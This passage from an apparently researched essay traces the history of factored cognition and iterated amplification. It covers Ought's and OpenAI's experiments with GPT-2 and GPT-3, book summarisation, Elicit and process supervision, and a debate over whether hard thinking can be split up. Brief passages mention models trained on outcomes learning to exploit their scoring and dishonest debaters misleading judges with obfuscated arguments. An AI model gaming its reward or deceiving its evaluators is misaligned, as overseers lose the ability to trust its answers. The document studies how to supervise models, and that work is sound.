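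Barnes and Irving agreed in 2025 that the later human studies had mostly not been demanding enough. Irving thought they had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each question, and she wanted to test whether they get the right answer very reliably. The usual standard is a statistically significant lead over a baseline, which requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Carro and colleagues' result would meet that standard but not Barnes's.

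Pfau suggested a task that might expose the problem. The debaters, but not the judge, see a proof from a mathematics textbook, and they debate whether the book uses one particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to explain why the textbook would not have done it that way, which requires the kind of expert intuition that the physics debaters could not put into words.

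## Early attempts to let models do the splitting

In the experiments with people, participants did work that the researchers hoped to hand over to models later. Four early projects, the first in 2018, tested models on parts of this work. The models often coped with subtasks that someone else had defined, but did poorly when they had to split up the task themselves. HCH depends on this ability to split tasks, because everyone in the tree chooses their own subquestions.

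### A network that copied a programmer's rule

One of the five toy tasks on which Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification concerns a permutation, a fixed way of rearranging 64 items. The question is where an item ends up after many rounds of the same rearrangement. If σ(x) is the new position of an item that was at position x, a hand-written rule cuts the number of rounds in half:

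σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find where an item is after 13 rounds, the program that applies this rule queries X, the model in training, for the item's position after six rounds. It then queries X for where an item at that position would be after six more, and looks up the last round itself. At first the program works out two or three rounds using lookups alone. Once X has learned those, the program can use X's answers to get four to seven rounds right, then eight to 15, and eventually 63.

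The second network, which stands in for the person in the full scheme, learned to imitate this program without seeing the whole permutation. The method took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers.

This network split questions only by copying a rule that already contained much of the solution. For example, to find the first step of the shortest route between two points, the rule compares X's current guess with a random neighbouring point and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. Someone who can write this rule already knows a way to find shortest routes, so the results can't show whether a model could have come up with the tree.

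The toy tasks also made it easier to choose training questions. The training set has to include every kind of subquestion that comes up, because X can help with 13 rounds of the permutation task, for example, only if it has practised six. In that task, the subquestions are smaller versions of the main question. For a question about a transit system, Christiano and colleagues expected that the AI system's designer would have to construct a suitable set.

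### GPT-2 on web searches and estimates

In 2019, Ought tried to get a language model to do the splitting. William Saunders led the work, and Jeff Wu of OpenAI helped fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on examples of the task). The first set of questions, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last, came from a public dataset called Complex Web Questions. GPT-2 broke each question into subquestions, Google answered them, and the system combined the answers. It got about 30 per cent of the questions right.

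This figure is weak evidence about GPT-2's ability to split questions. The wording of the Rutherford question makes it almost obvious that the steps are to look up his schools and then their founding dates. Ought did not report how the system did without the splitting step, or how many of its mistakes came from bad subquestions rather than bad search results.

The second set of questions was harder to split. Ought wrote its own estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh. For the number of cells in a certain tiny frog, the steps in the human demonstration were to find the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, then divide the first by the second, although the question doesn't mention volume. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15 per cent of the time on questions it had not trained on.

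Matching a particular person's steps is a harsh test. A model that divided the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would have a good plan, but it would not match the demonstration. On the other hand, the format made the task easier for GPT-2. Ought found that GPT-2 could learn from the demonstrations only if they were highly structured, with separate fields for the quantities and the formula, which made the task more like filling in a form than deciding freely what to ask.

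Ought also wanted to know how much data it would take to automate the participants' work. Earlier research had found that a model's prediction error follows a power law, falling in proportion to n⁻ᵇ, where n is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore always takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. If b = 0.3, that is about ten times as much, and reducing the error to a quarter takes about a hundred times. Ought confirmed the pattern on small splitting tasks and used it to choose the format for its demonstrations, but published no estimate for the participants' work as a whole. It described the GPT-2 results as "initial (weak) evidence" that fine-tuning models to split tasks might be promising.

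### Nested arithmetic with GPT-3

GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. EleutherAI, a research collective, used this ability to test factored cognition on arithmetic. The prompt contained ten worked examples like this one:

(9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 = (9 + −2 × 7) × 6 = (9 + −14) × 6 = −5 × 6 = −30

The model then received a new expression and could write out any number of steps. In the direct version, the examples showed only the problem and the answer, and the model had to answer immediately. An expression's depth is the minimum number of operations that must be done one after another.

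A second test used three branching functions, f, g and h. Each value of g depends on two values of f, and each value of h depends on two values of g. To evaluate h once, the model has to work out one value of h, two of g and four of f, the same seven-part tree as in the transit example. One call to GPT-3 listed the values needed, and another combined them.

| Depth | Nested, with steps | Nested, direct | Branching, split up | Branching, direct |
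|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

In the nested test, writing out the steps made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at depth 1 and eleven times as accurate at depth 3. This might be because a longer answer gives the model more computation. EleutherAI checked this by padding the direct version with spaces to the same length, and accuracy fell slightly, to 13.90 per cent at depth 1. Padding might confuse a model, but the result suggests that the gain came from writing down the intermediate results.

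So working in small steps lets a model reach answers that it can't reach in one go. However, GPT-3 did not have to discover the steps, because the prompt demonstrated the standard method of starting with the innermost brackets ten times. GPT-3 could also see the original expression and everything it had written so far, whereas each person in HCH sees only a single question.

The advantage also shrank in absolute terms, from 51 percentage points at depth 1 to 16 at depth 3. If each extra level had removed the same share of correct answers as the second did, accuracy at depth 3 would have been about 23 per cent, but it was 17. Errors compounded, as they did in Ought's film-review trees, and the steps also became harder. The model had to copy out the rest of the expression at every step, whereas a helper given only "1 − 3" would have had nothing to copy. The model often made mistakes with the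 brackets, and at depth 3, 46 per cent of its responses had the wrong number of steps or contained a step that a computer could not read.

The branching test did separate the pieces, and GPT-3's accuracy on it fell much faster. But the examples EleutherAI published for it contain mistakes. In one, g(x) is 2 × f(x + 1) + 5 × f(x − 3), so g(5) requires f(6) and f(2), but the example lists f(3) and f(7). In another, the text gives f(5) as 5 and then calculates with the correct value, 44. If GPT-3 received the examples as printed, it was learning to ignore some of the subanswers, and the scores probably understate what it could do.

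EleutherAI also tried word problems from the MathQA dataset, where the solver has to work out which calculations to do. With five choices per problem, guessing gives 20 per cent. GPT-3 scored 21.81 per cent with no examples and between 20.77 and 22.48 per cent with five. EleutherAI suspected that the example solutions left out too much. A solution may use the fact that distance is speed multiplied by time without stating it, and a model that imitates the solution still has to make that inference in a single step.

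### Summarising summaries of a book

OpenAI's project was much larger. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. Wu had helped with Ought's GPT-2 work, Ouyang had taken part in the physics debates, and Christiano was one of the team's two managers.

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), while the training books had more than 100,000 words on average. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. An average book had about 20 tasks at the second level and a handful above that. The model also received as many summaries of the preceding text as would fit,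 so it had some context for each piece.

Paid labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. A separate model was trained to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward for further training. Amplification was used at the higher levels, where a labeller comparing two summaries of a 20-page stretch read about a dozen short summaries by the model instead of the pages.

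This saved a lot of time. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues estimated that labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 of these tasks.

The project's results also supported one of Ought's reasons for switching from generation to evaluation. In a test on single passages with a smaller model, 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons worked better than 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect as summaries.

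Training at the higher levels was less successful. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book and the first summary above them did about as well on whole books as versions trained on the entire tree. The final full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues did not know why and could not rule out a bug. One likely problem was that labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were muddled. Skill learned at the bottom of the tree carried over to the top, which is encouraging, but iterated amplification needs each new round of training to improve the model.

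The team did not attempt distillation. A model that summarized a book in one step would have needed to take in the whole book, so the finished system still had to work through the full tree for each book.

### A dead character at a wedding

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15 per cent a 5, so roughly four in five scored lower. Summaries written by people averaged about 6, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021).

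Many of the summaries read like a list of events. Labellers complained most often that the model confused characters. The narrator of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* is a girl who dies in a car crash and watches over her family and her best friend, Mo. In one summary, which labellers rated 2, Mo dies in the crash and then turns up at a wedding, where she notices her mother standing alone. Someone who had read the book would not make this mistake, but it is easy to make from a passage in which a dead narrator says "I".

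The higher levels could not easily correct such errors, because labellers judged each summary only against the text directly below it. If a lower summary said the wrong character had died, an accurate summary of it would repeat the mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers and the model look back at the book, but GPT-3's limited context and the extra complexity prevented this.

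Other errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Ought's film-review judges made the same kind of mistake when they took "rich kids" to mean teenagers. Both people and GPT-3 made errors when the context they needed was elsewhere, so a stronger model would not necessarily have done better with the same passage.

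Wu and colleagues described a harder case, a book in which resentment builds through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so none reaches the summary of the whole book, even if the resentment is the main theme. A clue in a detective story can be lost the same way, because nobody summarising chapter 2 knows that it will matter in chapter 30.

A person at the top of HCH could ask about resentment or clues directly. Wu and colleagues tried something similar in a small trial with 100 questions about books and film scripts. They added each question to the prompt at every level of the tree, so that the summaries would focus on what was relevant to it. The final text contained a correct answer to 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for the ordinary summaries. The model had to work through the entire tree again for each question, which took much more computation.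 But the improvement didn't require a better model, which shows that some information had been lost because the model was given the same instruction for every passage.

### Whole books in one prompt

Models no longer need to cut up a novel. The product page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a limit of a million tokens for the model, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and Google Cloud's *Long context* lists the same limit for Gemini. That is nearly 500 times GPT-3's limit. The 150 novels that Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues collected for *Attention Flows* (2026) average about 147,000 tokens, and the longest has fewer than 500,000.

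Models tend to do better when they read a whole text at once than when they read selected parts. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,124 questions about 103 novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, answered 79.6 per cent correctly with the full text and 60.6 per cent when it had to search for passages over several rounds. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) reports that searching through chapter summaries worked no better than an ordinary search on very long novels.

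Models still read books unevenly. Hicke and colleagues found that model-written summaries give more weight to the ends of novels than human summaries do. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had models summarize 25 classics both from the text and from memory. Having the text usually helped, but for a few books, including *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory often scored higher.

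A model with the larger input limit no longer needs a book split into parts, but splitting still helps the labeller. To check a summary of an unfamiliar novel, a labeller must either spend about 12 hours reading the book or trust summaries of its parts.

### Who chose the split

| Experiment | Who decided how to split the task | Who worked on the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, toy tasks | A programmer, whose rule a network copied | The model in training |
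| Ought, web questions | GPT-2, after fine-tuning | Google |
| Ought, estimates | GPT-2, after training on human examples | Nobody, as only the steps counted |
| EleutherAI, arithmetic | The researchers, through worked examples | GPT-3 |
| EleutherAI, word problems | GPT-3, with at most five examples | GPT-3 |
| Wu and colleagues, books | A fixed program | GPT-3 |

The clearest successes came from experiments in which a person had decided in advance how to split the task. When models had to choose the split themselves, they scored 30 per cent on questions whose wording suggested it, achieved a 15 per cent match on estimates, and performed at roughly chance on word problems. Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to split hard real-world tasks.

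This pattern fits the explanation that the models were too weak. If GPT-2 could rarely find the two quantities in a question about a frog, it could not have replaced the people who were trying to devise questions for Ought's judges. But the tasks with a known split were also more orderly, and GPT-3 might have been unable to carry out the steps of the word problems even with a perfect list of them. To tell whether the model failed at splitting the problems or at carrying out the steps, someone would have had to give it a person's split of the same problems and measure how much its score improved. Neither Ought nor EleutherAI reported such a comparison.

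## How Ought and OpenAI's researchers moved to other work

Ought finished its last experiments with people at the end of 2019 and then turned to building software. Irving, Christiano and Barnes, who had worked together on the physics debates at OpenAI, all left for other organisations. The dates suggest that the research may have stalled only because the researchers' priorities changed, but disappointing results could have caused that change.

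### From film reviews to forecasts

In February 2020, a month after publishing the film-review study, Ought (2020) still described its work as "mostly with human experts". By October its focus had moved to Elicit, which Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) introduced as a tool for forecasts that depend on human judgement because there is too little data for a statistical model. Ought said it had built the tool since finishing the evaluation experiments.

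One example was whether the US Supreme Court would overturn Roe v. Wade if President Trump nominated another justice. A forecaster had split this question into parts and given each a probability based on what he believed about Trump and the court. At first, Elicit's users would do nearly all of this splitting themselves. Elicit would learn from them to suggest single subquestions and, eventually, entire decompositions for the user to accept or reject. As in the original plan for factored cognition, models would gradually take over the work, but from people who wanted the answers rather than paid participants.

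Ought wrote that outperforming human forecasters would probably require "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate". Nine months after the film-review study, it considered factored evaluation neither proven nor disproven. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in the meantime. Judging by the dates, this probably made the new plan look more practical.

Ought did not focus on forecasting for long. It found that forecasters mostly lacked good research and reasoning, and that better forecasting software would not provide these. In 2021 it turned Elicit into a research assistant that finds academic papers, summarises them and answers questions about them. By August 2022, about 10,000 people a month were using it.

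In September 2023, Ought sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of its staff moved there. The company is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Ought's board (Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt) made the decision and expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, although it might resume activities if its shares in Elicit paid off. After that, Ought hardly had the staff to run the experiments it had recommended in January 2020.

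### Whether Ought ran out of money

Ought's largest donor before 2022 was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since become Coefficient Giving. The table lists the main sums.

| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 |
| Announced February 2020 | Paul Christiano | $900,000 |
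| Announced February 2020 | Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others | $290,559 |
| May 2022 | Future Fund | $5 million |
| Announced September 2023 | Investors in the new company | $9 million |

In February 2020, Ought announced $3.8 million in funding, the total of the four sums from November 2019 to February 2020 (Ought, 2020). At Ought's rate of spending, this money would have lasted almost four years, and judging for a larger follow-up to the film-review study would have used only a small part of it. Lack of money therefore cannot explain why Ought stopped.

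The donors do not seem to have demanded a product either. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* describes Ought's work as research on factored cognition, and Open Philanthropy let Ought decide how to spend the money. But its notes on the 2018 grant show that, before running any serious experiments, Ought already expected to become more "application-driven" over time, depending on how the research went.

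Money may have mattered more later. EA Forum's page on Ought lists $5 million from the Future Fund, more than Open Philanthropy had given in total. According to Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, a $5 million grant in May 2022 was for building Elicit. That grant would have made it awkward to return to human experiments, but those had ended more than two years earlier. The board also gave fundraising as a reason for the spin-off, since a company could attract investors and grow.

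### The reasons Ought gave in 2022

In its public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought explained why it was pursuing alignment research through a product. Stuhlmüller, who gave the main answer, said the staff had struggled to choose tasks for the early experiments and to tell whether failures came from the task or the method. He added that the findings had seemed unlikely to hold up in real use.

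This was a serious obstacle because it made results hard to interpret. If judges accepted too many false claims about films, the reason might be that nobody can judge an argument in pieces, or that film reviews rely too much on tone. The researchers could try arithmetic instead, but success might only mean that arithmetic is easy to split. They would learn more from a task that people definitely needed the method to do, but in 2019 they had no way of knowing which tasks those were.

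Having a product with users made it easier to choose tasks. If medical researchers need to know whether a trial used a placebo, that question is worth getting right, whether or not it is the ideal test of decomposition. Stuhlmüller called the difficulty of choosing tasks an underrated obstacle for many alignment researchers. His other, less theoretical reasons for building a product were that the team liked building things, users gave them faster feedback, and alignment research would eventually have to work outside the laboratory.

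He acknowledged that even in 2022, models were "barely capable enough to be acceptable stand-ins for crowd workers" (people hired online for small jobs), which limited what Ought could learn from the models. This indirectly supports the explanation that the models were too weak. OpenAI's team had found such workers too hurried to judge a physics debate. If the models of 2022 could only just replace them, GPT-2 could not have replaced Ought's judges in 2019.

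Stuhlmüller was defending a strategy Ought had already chosen, and Ought was also recruiting, so he had some incentive to present the change as a lesson learned. But Ought had raised similar complaints before it had a product to defend. In 2019 Stuhlmüller warned about experiments that reveal nothing about the question of interest, and after the film-review study Ought suggested trying an easier task.

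### Supervising the steps

Ought described Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition because the software answers a question through many small steps. From 2022, Ought also used the term *process supervision*, which means supervising the steps a system takes to reach an answer as well as the answer. Outcome supervision rewards a good final result regardless of how the model reached it.

In an April 2022 summary of its work, Ought argued that outcome supervision, which trains a model on its final results, fails where outcomes are unavailable, as with a forecast about the distant future. It can also teach a model to exploit the scoring, as when an adviser on eye surgery is rewarded for sounding convincing. A system made of separately supervised steps is less able to exploit the scoring, because no single training signal trains the whole chain to please the person who receives the final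 answer.

At the 2022 session, Ought's staff illustrated the method with the question "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. The question splits as follows:

- Were the participants blinded (kept from knowing their treatment)?
  - Did the trial use a placebo?
    - Which parts of the paper mention one?
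    - Does a given paragraph say that the trial used one?
  - Did participants know whether they were getting it?
- Were the researchers blinded too?

At the lowest level, a model reads one paragraph and returns a level of confidence and the phrases that support its answer. Suppose a paper about a sleeping pill describes identical dummy capsules in paragraph 12 and reports in paragraph 20 that the participants could not tell which they had. Paragraph 31 mentions that the doctors who rated everyone's sleep had a list of who took what. Only the participants were blinded, so the study was not double-blind. A user who doubts this can read paragraph 31. If the system had missed that paragraph, its developer could see that the search had failed rather than the reasoning.

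OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) uses "process supervision" in a slightly different sense, to mean rewarding a model for each correct step in solving a mathematical problem. OpenAI reported better results than with rewards for correct final answers. But one model writes the whole solution and can see all its earlier steps, so this kind of process supervision does not require factored cognition.

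### What the decompositions achieved

In 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a free program that displays a system's calls to a language model as a tree. In the same announcement in its *Updates*, Ought introduced the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial on writing programs that split up questions. A programmer could now inspect hundreds of subanswers in an afternoon, whereas Ought had once waited more than two months for a tree of 42 subquestions.

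*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reported what Ought achieved with these tools. The researchers started with Elicit's existing method, in which a small model picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and a version of GPT-3 answered from that paragraph alone. They ran it on papers for which they had the correct answers, used ICE to find the step that had failed, and improved that step, often by splitting it further. Then they repeated the process. The table shows accuracy on papers they had set aside for the final test.

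| Question | Cases | Elicit's existing method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper describe? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Various questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

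The improvements were large, but some of the tasks were easier than they look. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 per cent on the first question, getting two fewer trials right than the improved method. It scored 10 per cent on the second question, where finding a keyword is not enough. On the question about sticking to the treatment, the papers gave no information for 79 of the 135 groups. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would therefore have scored about 59 per cent, better than Elicit's existing method and 11 points below the improved one.

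Reppert and colleagues had also tried to copy how a person would look for a placebo. The system listed the groups in the trial, then checked whether one received a placebo and whether participants could have told which group they were in. These steps contributed almost nothing because whenever the system found a likely placebo group, it also flagged the possibility that participants had known their group, and so gave no clear answer. Nearly all the improvement came from asking whether there was a placebo, one paragraph at a time, and combining the answers.

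Most of the splits helped because they let the model make better use of a long paper. On the question about sticking to the treatment, the existing method wrongly answered "not mentioned" 51 times, and each time it had picked a paragraph that did not contain the answer. Putting the paper itself into the prompt helped the model of the time only a little, and it got 69 per cent on the first placebo question that way. Later models handle long texts far better, so they may gain less from this kind of splitting. Part of the improvement came from adding worked examples to the prompt. On the language-processing papers, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 38 to 55 per cent, and the examples raised it to 69.

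Correct subanswers do not guarantee a correct conclusion either. In a 2022 study by Press and colleagues, cited by Reppert and colleagues, a model that had answered every subquestion correctly still got the main question wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

People again designed nearly all the splits, as in the most successful of the early experiments with models. They also had the correct answers throughout. Iterated amplification is meant for questions where nobody has the answer. A developer could not have used ICE this way on such questions, because they could not have told which trees had gone wrong.

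### Whether a product could test the original idea

Elicit might reasonably have disappointed someone who wanted to know whether factored cognition could keep a powerful AI system honest. In the album-review game, a malicious expert tried to mislead the judges in every way the rules allowed. Elicit's models made mistakes, but nobody rewarded them for deceiving the user, and an expert who doubted an answer about a placebo could check the paper.

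A reader of the April 2022 summary asked whether Ought had considered focusing less on a commercially successful product and more on designing safe systems. Ought replied that as a non-profit it had no obligation to succeed commercially, and would pursue commercial success only where this "furthers aligned reasoning". In August, Stuhlmüller added that Ought would probably find it harder to balance research and product if it were a for-profit. Thirteen months later, Elicit was a separate company with investors. It kept Ought's mission, but it no longer had the non-profit status that Ought and Stuhlmüller had relied on in their answers.

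Ought's better argument was about competition. If systems trained end to end work better than systems made of checkable steps, developers will use them even if they are less safe. Reppert and colleagues expected that, without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision" in performance. Ought wanted to use Elicit to prove that a safer design could also be the more useful one, so that others would adopt it out of self-interest. Proving this required a product that people chose to use.

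This is a good reason to build Elicit, but Elicit addresses a different question from the human experiments, which tested whether people could reach or judge difficult conclusions by working on isolated pieces. Ought's *Elicit* (2022) describes a literature review that combined about ten kinds of subtask, such as searching, summarising and extracting the number of participants. The tool could become popular even if factored cognition failed on every harder problem.

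Ought did plan to get closer to the original question. It wanted Elicit to split vague questions automatically, for example by turning "What was the effect?" into a list of the groups, treatments and outcomes in a paper. It also intended to test debates about scientific claims. Under its roadmap, Elicit would begin helping in 2025 with any task involving evidence, arguments, plans or decisions. In January 2023, however, Reppert and colleagues described even their own decompositions as fairly simple and listed automatic splitting as future work.

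### Christiano's return to theory

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In April 2021, he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was now working full-time at a new non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A few days later, he answered questions from the public about the move.

Christiano said he left OpenAI largely out of a "desire to work on more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment". He had generally expected to return to such work, and would probably have done so sooner if Irving's departure had not left him in charge of the alignment team. He also had less reason to stay because many of the colleagues he used to talk to had left. None of these reasons concerned the experiments with people.

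Another of his answers does suggest a connection with the results. When someone asked which work he was most proud of, he mentioned a series of theoretical steps that led to iterated amplification, then to "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification", and then to his current project. He did not say what the limits were. But only four months earlier, he and Barnes had published their report on obfuscated arguments and concluded that theory or machine-learning experiments would probably be more useful than further experiments with people.

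Christiano still thought that if AI suddenly reached dangerous levels, existing work on debate and iterated amplification would be moderately helpful to developers who wanted models to help evaluate other models. But his own aim had become more ambitious. He wanted a method that "really looks on paper like it should just work", and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that one could be developed. For that purpose, a convincing example of how a method could fail is more useful than a success rate from a few dozen debates.

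He remained a funder and board member of Ought. He was enthusiastic about Elicit but thought the main question was whether Ought could make an excellent product. He later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board.

Irving stayed closer to the original subject. He led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, then moved to the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, for reasons he explains in *Why I joined AISI*. His work on debate there consisted of proofs, including those for the 2025 protocol that uses probabilities. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he announced that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research.

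Barnes went on to lead METR, which began as an ARC project and tests what AI models can do. Other researchers from the early experiments began working on models that help people judge answers. In June 2022, William Saunders, Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues published a paper on models that criticise their own work.

### Cause or consequence

In January 2020 Ought had money, applicants for its paid jobs, a board of academic reviewers and detailed plans for the next study, so it probably hadn't already lost interest. It most likely reconsidered because another careful experiment had been inconclusive. Ought had wanted to build applications since 2018, so it may have needed less discouragement to change direction than a purely academic group would have.

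The film-review study left open whether splitting could work but gave no indication of which experiment to try next, so it made sense for Ought to look for a different setting. Ought would probably have tried a third level if a second had clearly improved the judges' verdicts, and it would have had little reason to base a product on splitting if splitting had clearly made the verdicts worse.

It is less clear why OpenAI's researchers moved on. Christiano preferred theory anyway, and colleagues were leaving for reasons he did not explain, so the debates might have ended around then even if they had gone well. But obfuscated arguments gave him a theoretical problem to work on.

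Changed priorities explain why nobody resumed the experiments better than they explain why the experiments stopped. By late 2023, most of Ought's former staff worked for Elicit, and Christiano, Irving and Barnes all had other jobs. Stuhlmüller kept thinking about the old problem, and after the disappointing story debates of 2022 he wondered how much of the failure came from giving judges so little context and how much from the way the researchers had let people interact with the models.

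## The dispute over whether hard thinking can be split up

Ought and OpenAI's researchers had other reasons to change course, but the project would have failed under any plan if hard thinking can't be split into small pieces. Several critics thought it can't, based less on Ought's results than on what they knew about companies, design teams and bureaucracies. Their opponents replied that a tree of AI copies would differ from all of these.

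### The argument from organisations

John Wentworth made the most sweeping version of the argument in his 2022 rant. It has three premises:

1. People are bad at splitting up intellectual work, as anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows.
2. HCH consists of imitations of people, so it would have the same trouble.
3. An alignment method that relies on splitting problems needs nearly every problem to split well.

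Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but knows no law, and who hires a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He expects that an owner with legal expertise would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same problem with product designers and engineers. People have had strong financial reasons to solve it for centuries, but in his view they still have no good general solution.

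This comparison sets a higher standard than any one round of iterated amplification has to meet. Christiano and colleagues asked only that a team do somewhat better than one of its members, and the owner and the lawyer probably write a better contract together than either would alone. The example is stronger evidence against the bolder claim that a tree of people could eventually match any intelligent system, because one system might have both kinds of knowledge.

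A reader objected that companies achieve things that individuals can't, and that nearly all start-ups worth over $100 million have more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person because they work a hundred times as many hours, but factored cognition requires them to do it without anyone doing a large part of the work. He also thought that becoming valuable leads companies to hire people, and noted that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion.

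Another reader estimated from a handful of projects, mostly in programming, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A hundred people would then produce only ten times as much as one, but a tree of 10³⁰ copies would produce 10¹⁵ times as much as one copy. The rule comes from teams of up to 100 people, so it shouldn't be trusted at that scale. Still, the calculation shows that diminishing returns alone don't refute iterated amplification. To refute it, output would have to stop growing altogether at some size.

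Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, and gives assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. He would be much more optimistic about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world. But he thinks solving alignment involves a great many subproblems, and that just one that people can't split could ruin the result. If a project has 100 essential subproblems, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

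That calculation assumes there is no way around a subproblem that doesn't split, but a group that gets stuck could try a different approach. Developers might also use a tree for a more limited purpose, such as checking a model's work on tasks known to divide well, and it could be useful there even if it failed on other tasks. Wentworth's third premise is therefore convincing for a system meant to solve alignment by itself, but less so for one that helps people supervise models.

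### Copies with a shared goal

Rohin Shah thought Wentworth had overlooked several differences between employees and copies of an AI system. One was that people in a bureaucracy often don't seem to care about its official goals. Wentworth asked why imitations of people would be any better. Shah answered that he was imagining a system with roughly human abilities that was only trying to do its task, without people's other desires. He admitted that building such a system might be the hard part. But he thought even copies with human desires would have less office politics, because they would be identical.

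Wei Dai, who was himself sceptical of HCH, made a related point about Wentworth's evidence. Economists explain many of the inefficiencies in firms by assuming that people have different interests, and most of the inefficiencies in their models disappear without that assumption. Real organisations also have to economise on expensive staff, whereas HCH has unlimited free labour and could add as many coordinators as it needed. Wei Dai asked why the failures of organisations should carry over to HCH, which has neither problem.

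Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still need to find out what a piece of work is worth, what it costs and who contributed to the result. Most of the start-ups he had worked for had about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing, but they still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another participant in the discussion supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted one another to be honest, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules about walks and takeaway food. Eventually they agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This greatly reduced the negotiating because the price gave them a quick way to weigh one person's walk against another's risk.

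Wei Dai didn't dispute this, but pointed out that detailed, labour-intensive work isn't necessarily a problem when labour is free. Ought's relay somewhat supports Wentworth, because its volunteers shared a goal and had no careers at stake, although they differed in skill far more than copies of one model would.

Shah's second difference concerns training. Suppose a group needs 1,000 hours to work out a good method for dividing problems, and each new member needs ten hours to learn it. A company with 10,000 employees would spend 101,000 hours in total. If one model fills every position, the developers only have to work out the method and train the model once, and every copy knows it. Wentworth accepted this argument. He added that if so much depended on it, the published proposals should give it a more central role and researchers should already be testing it on people. He thought some of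 Ought's work was roughly that kind of test.

Shah also argued that a tree of 10³⁰ agents would be large enough to use strategies that no company can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies' problems seem to get worse as they grow, and that people could defend almost any idea by supposing that things change at an enormous scale. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before. He expected that it would, mainly because of the other differences.

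The two agreed more when they imagined working with copies of themselves. Shah thought that a coalition of Rohins would do far better than one Rohin if they had time to practise and adapt a method. Wentworth thought that a small team of Johns would do much better than he would alone, but that they wouldn't use very many Johns. He was also fairly comfortable with a simulated society of his copies in which they formed small teams, discussed their work at length and offered rewards for solving problems. His main objection was to a hierarchy in which each person gets only a little time and a narrow question.

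### Knowledge that has to be in one head

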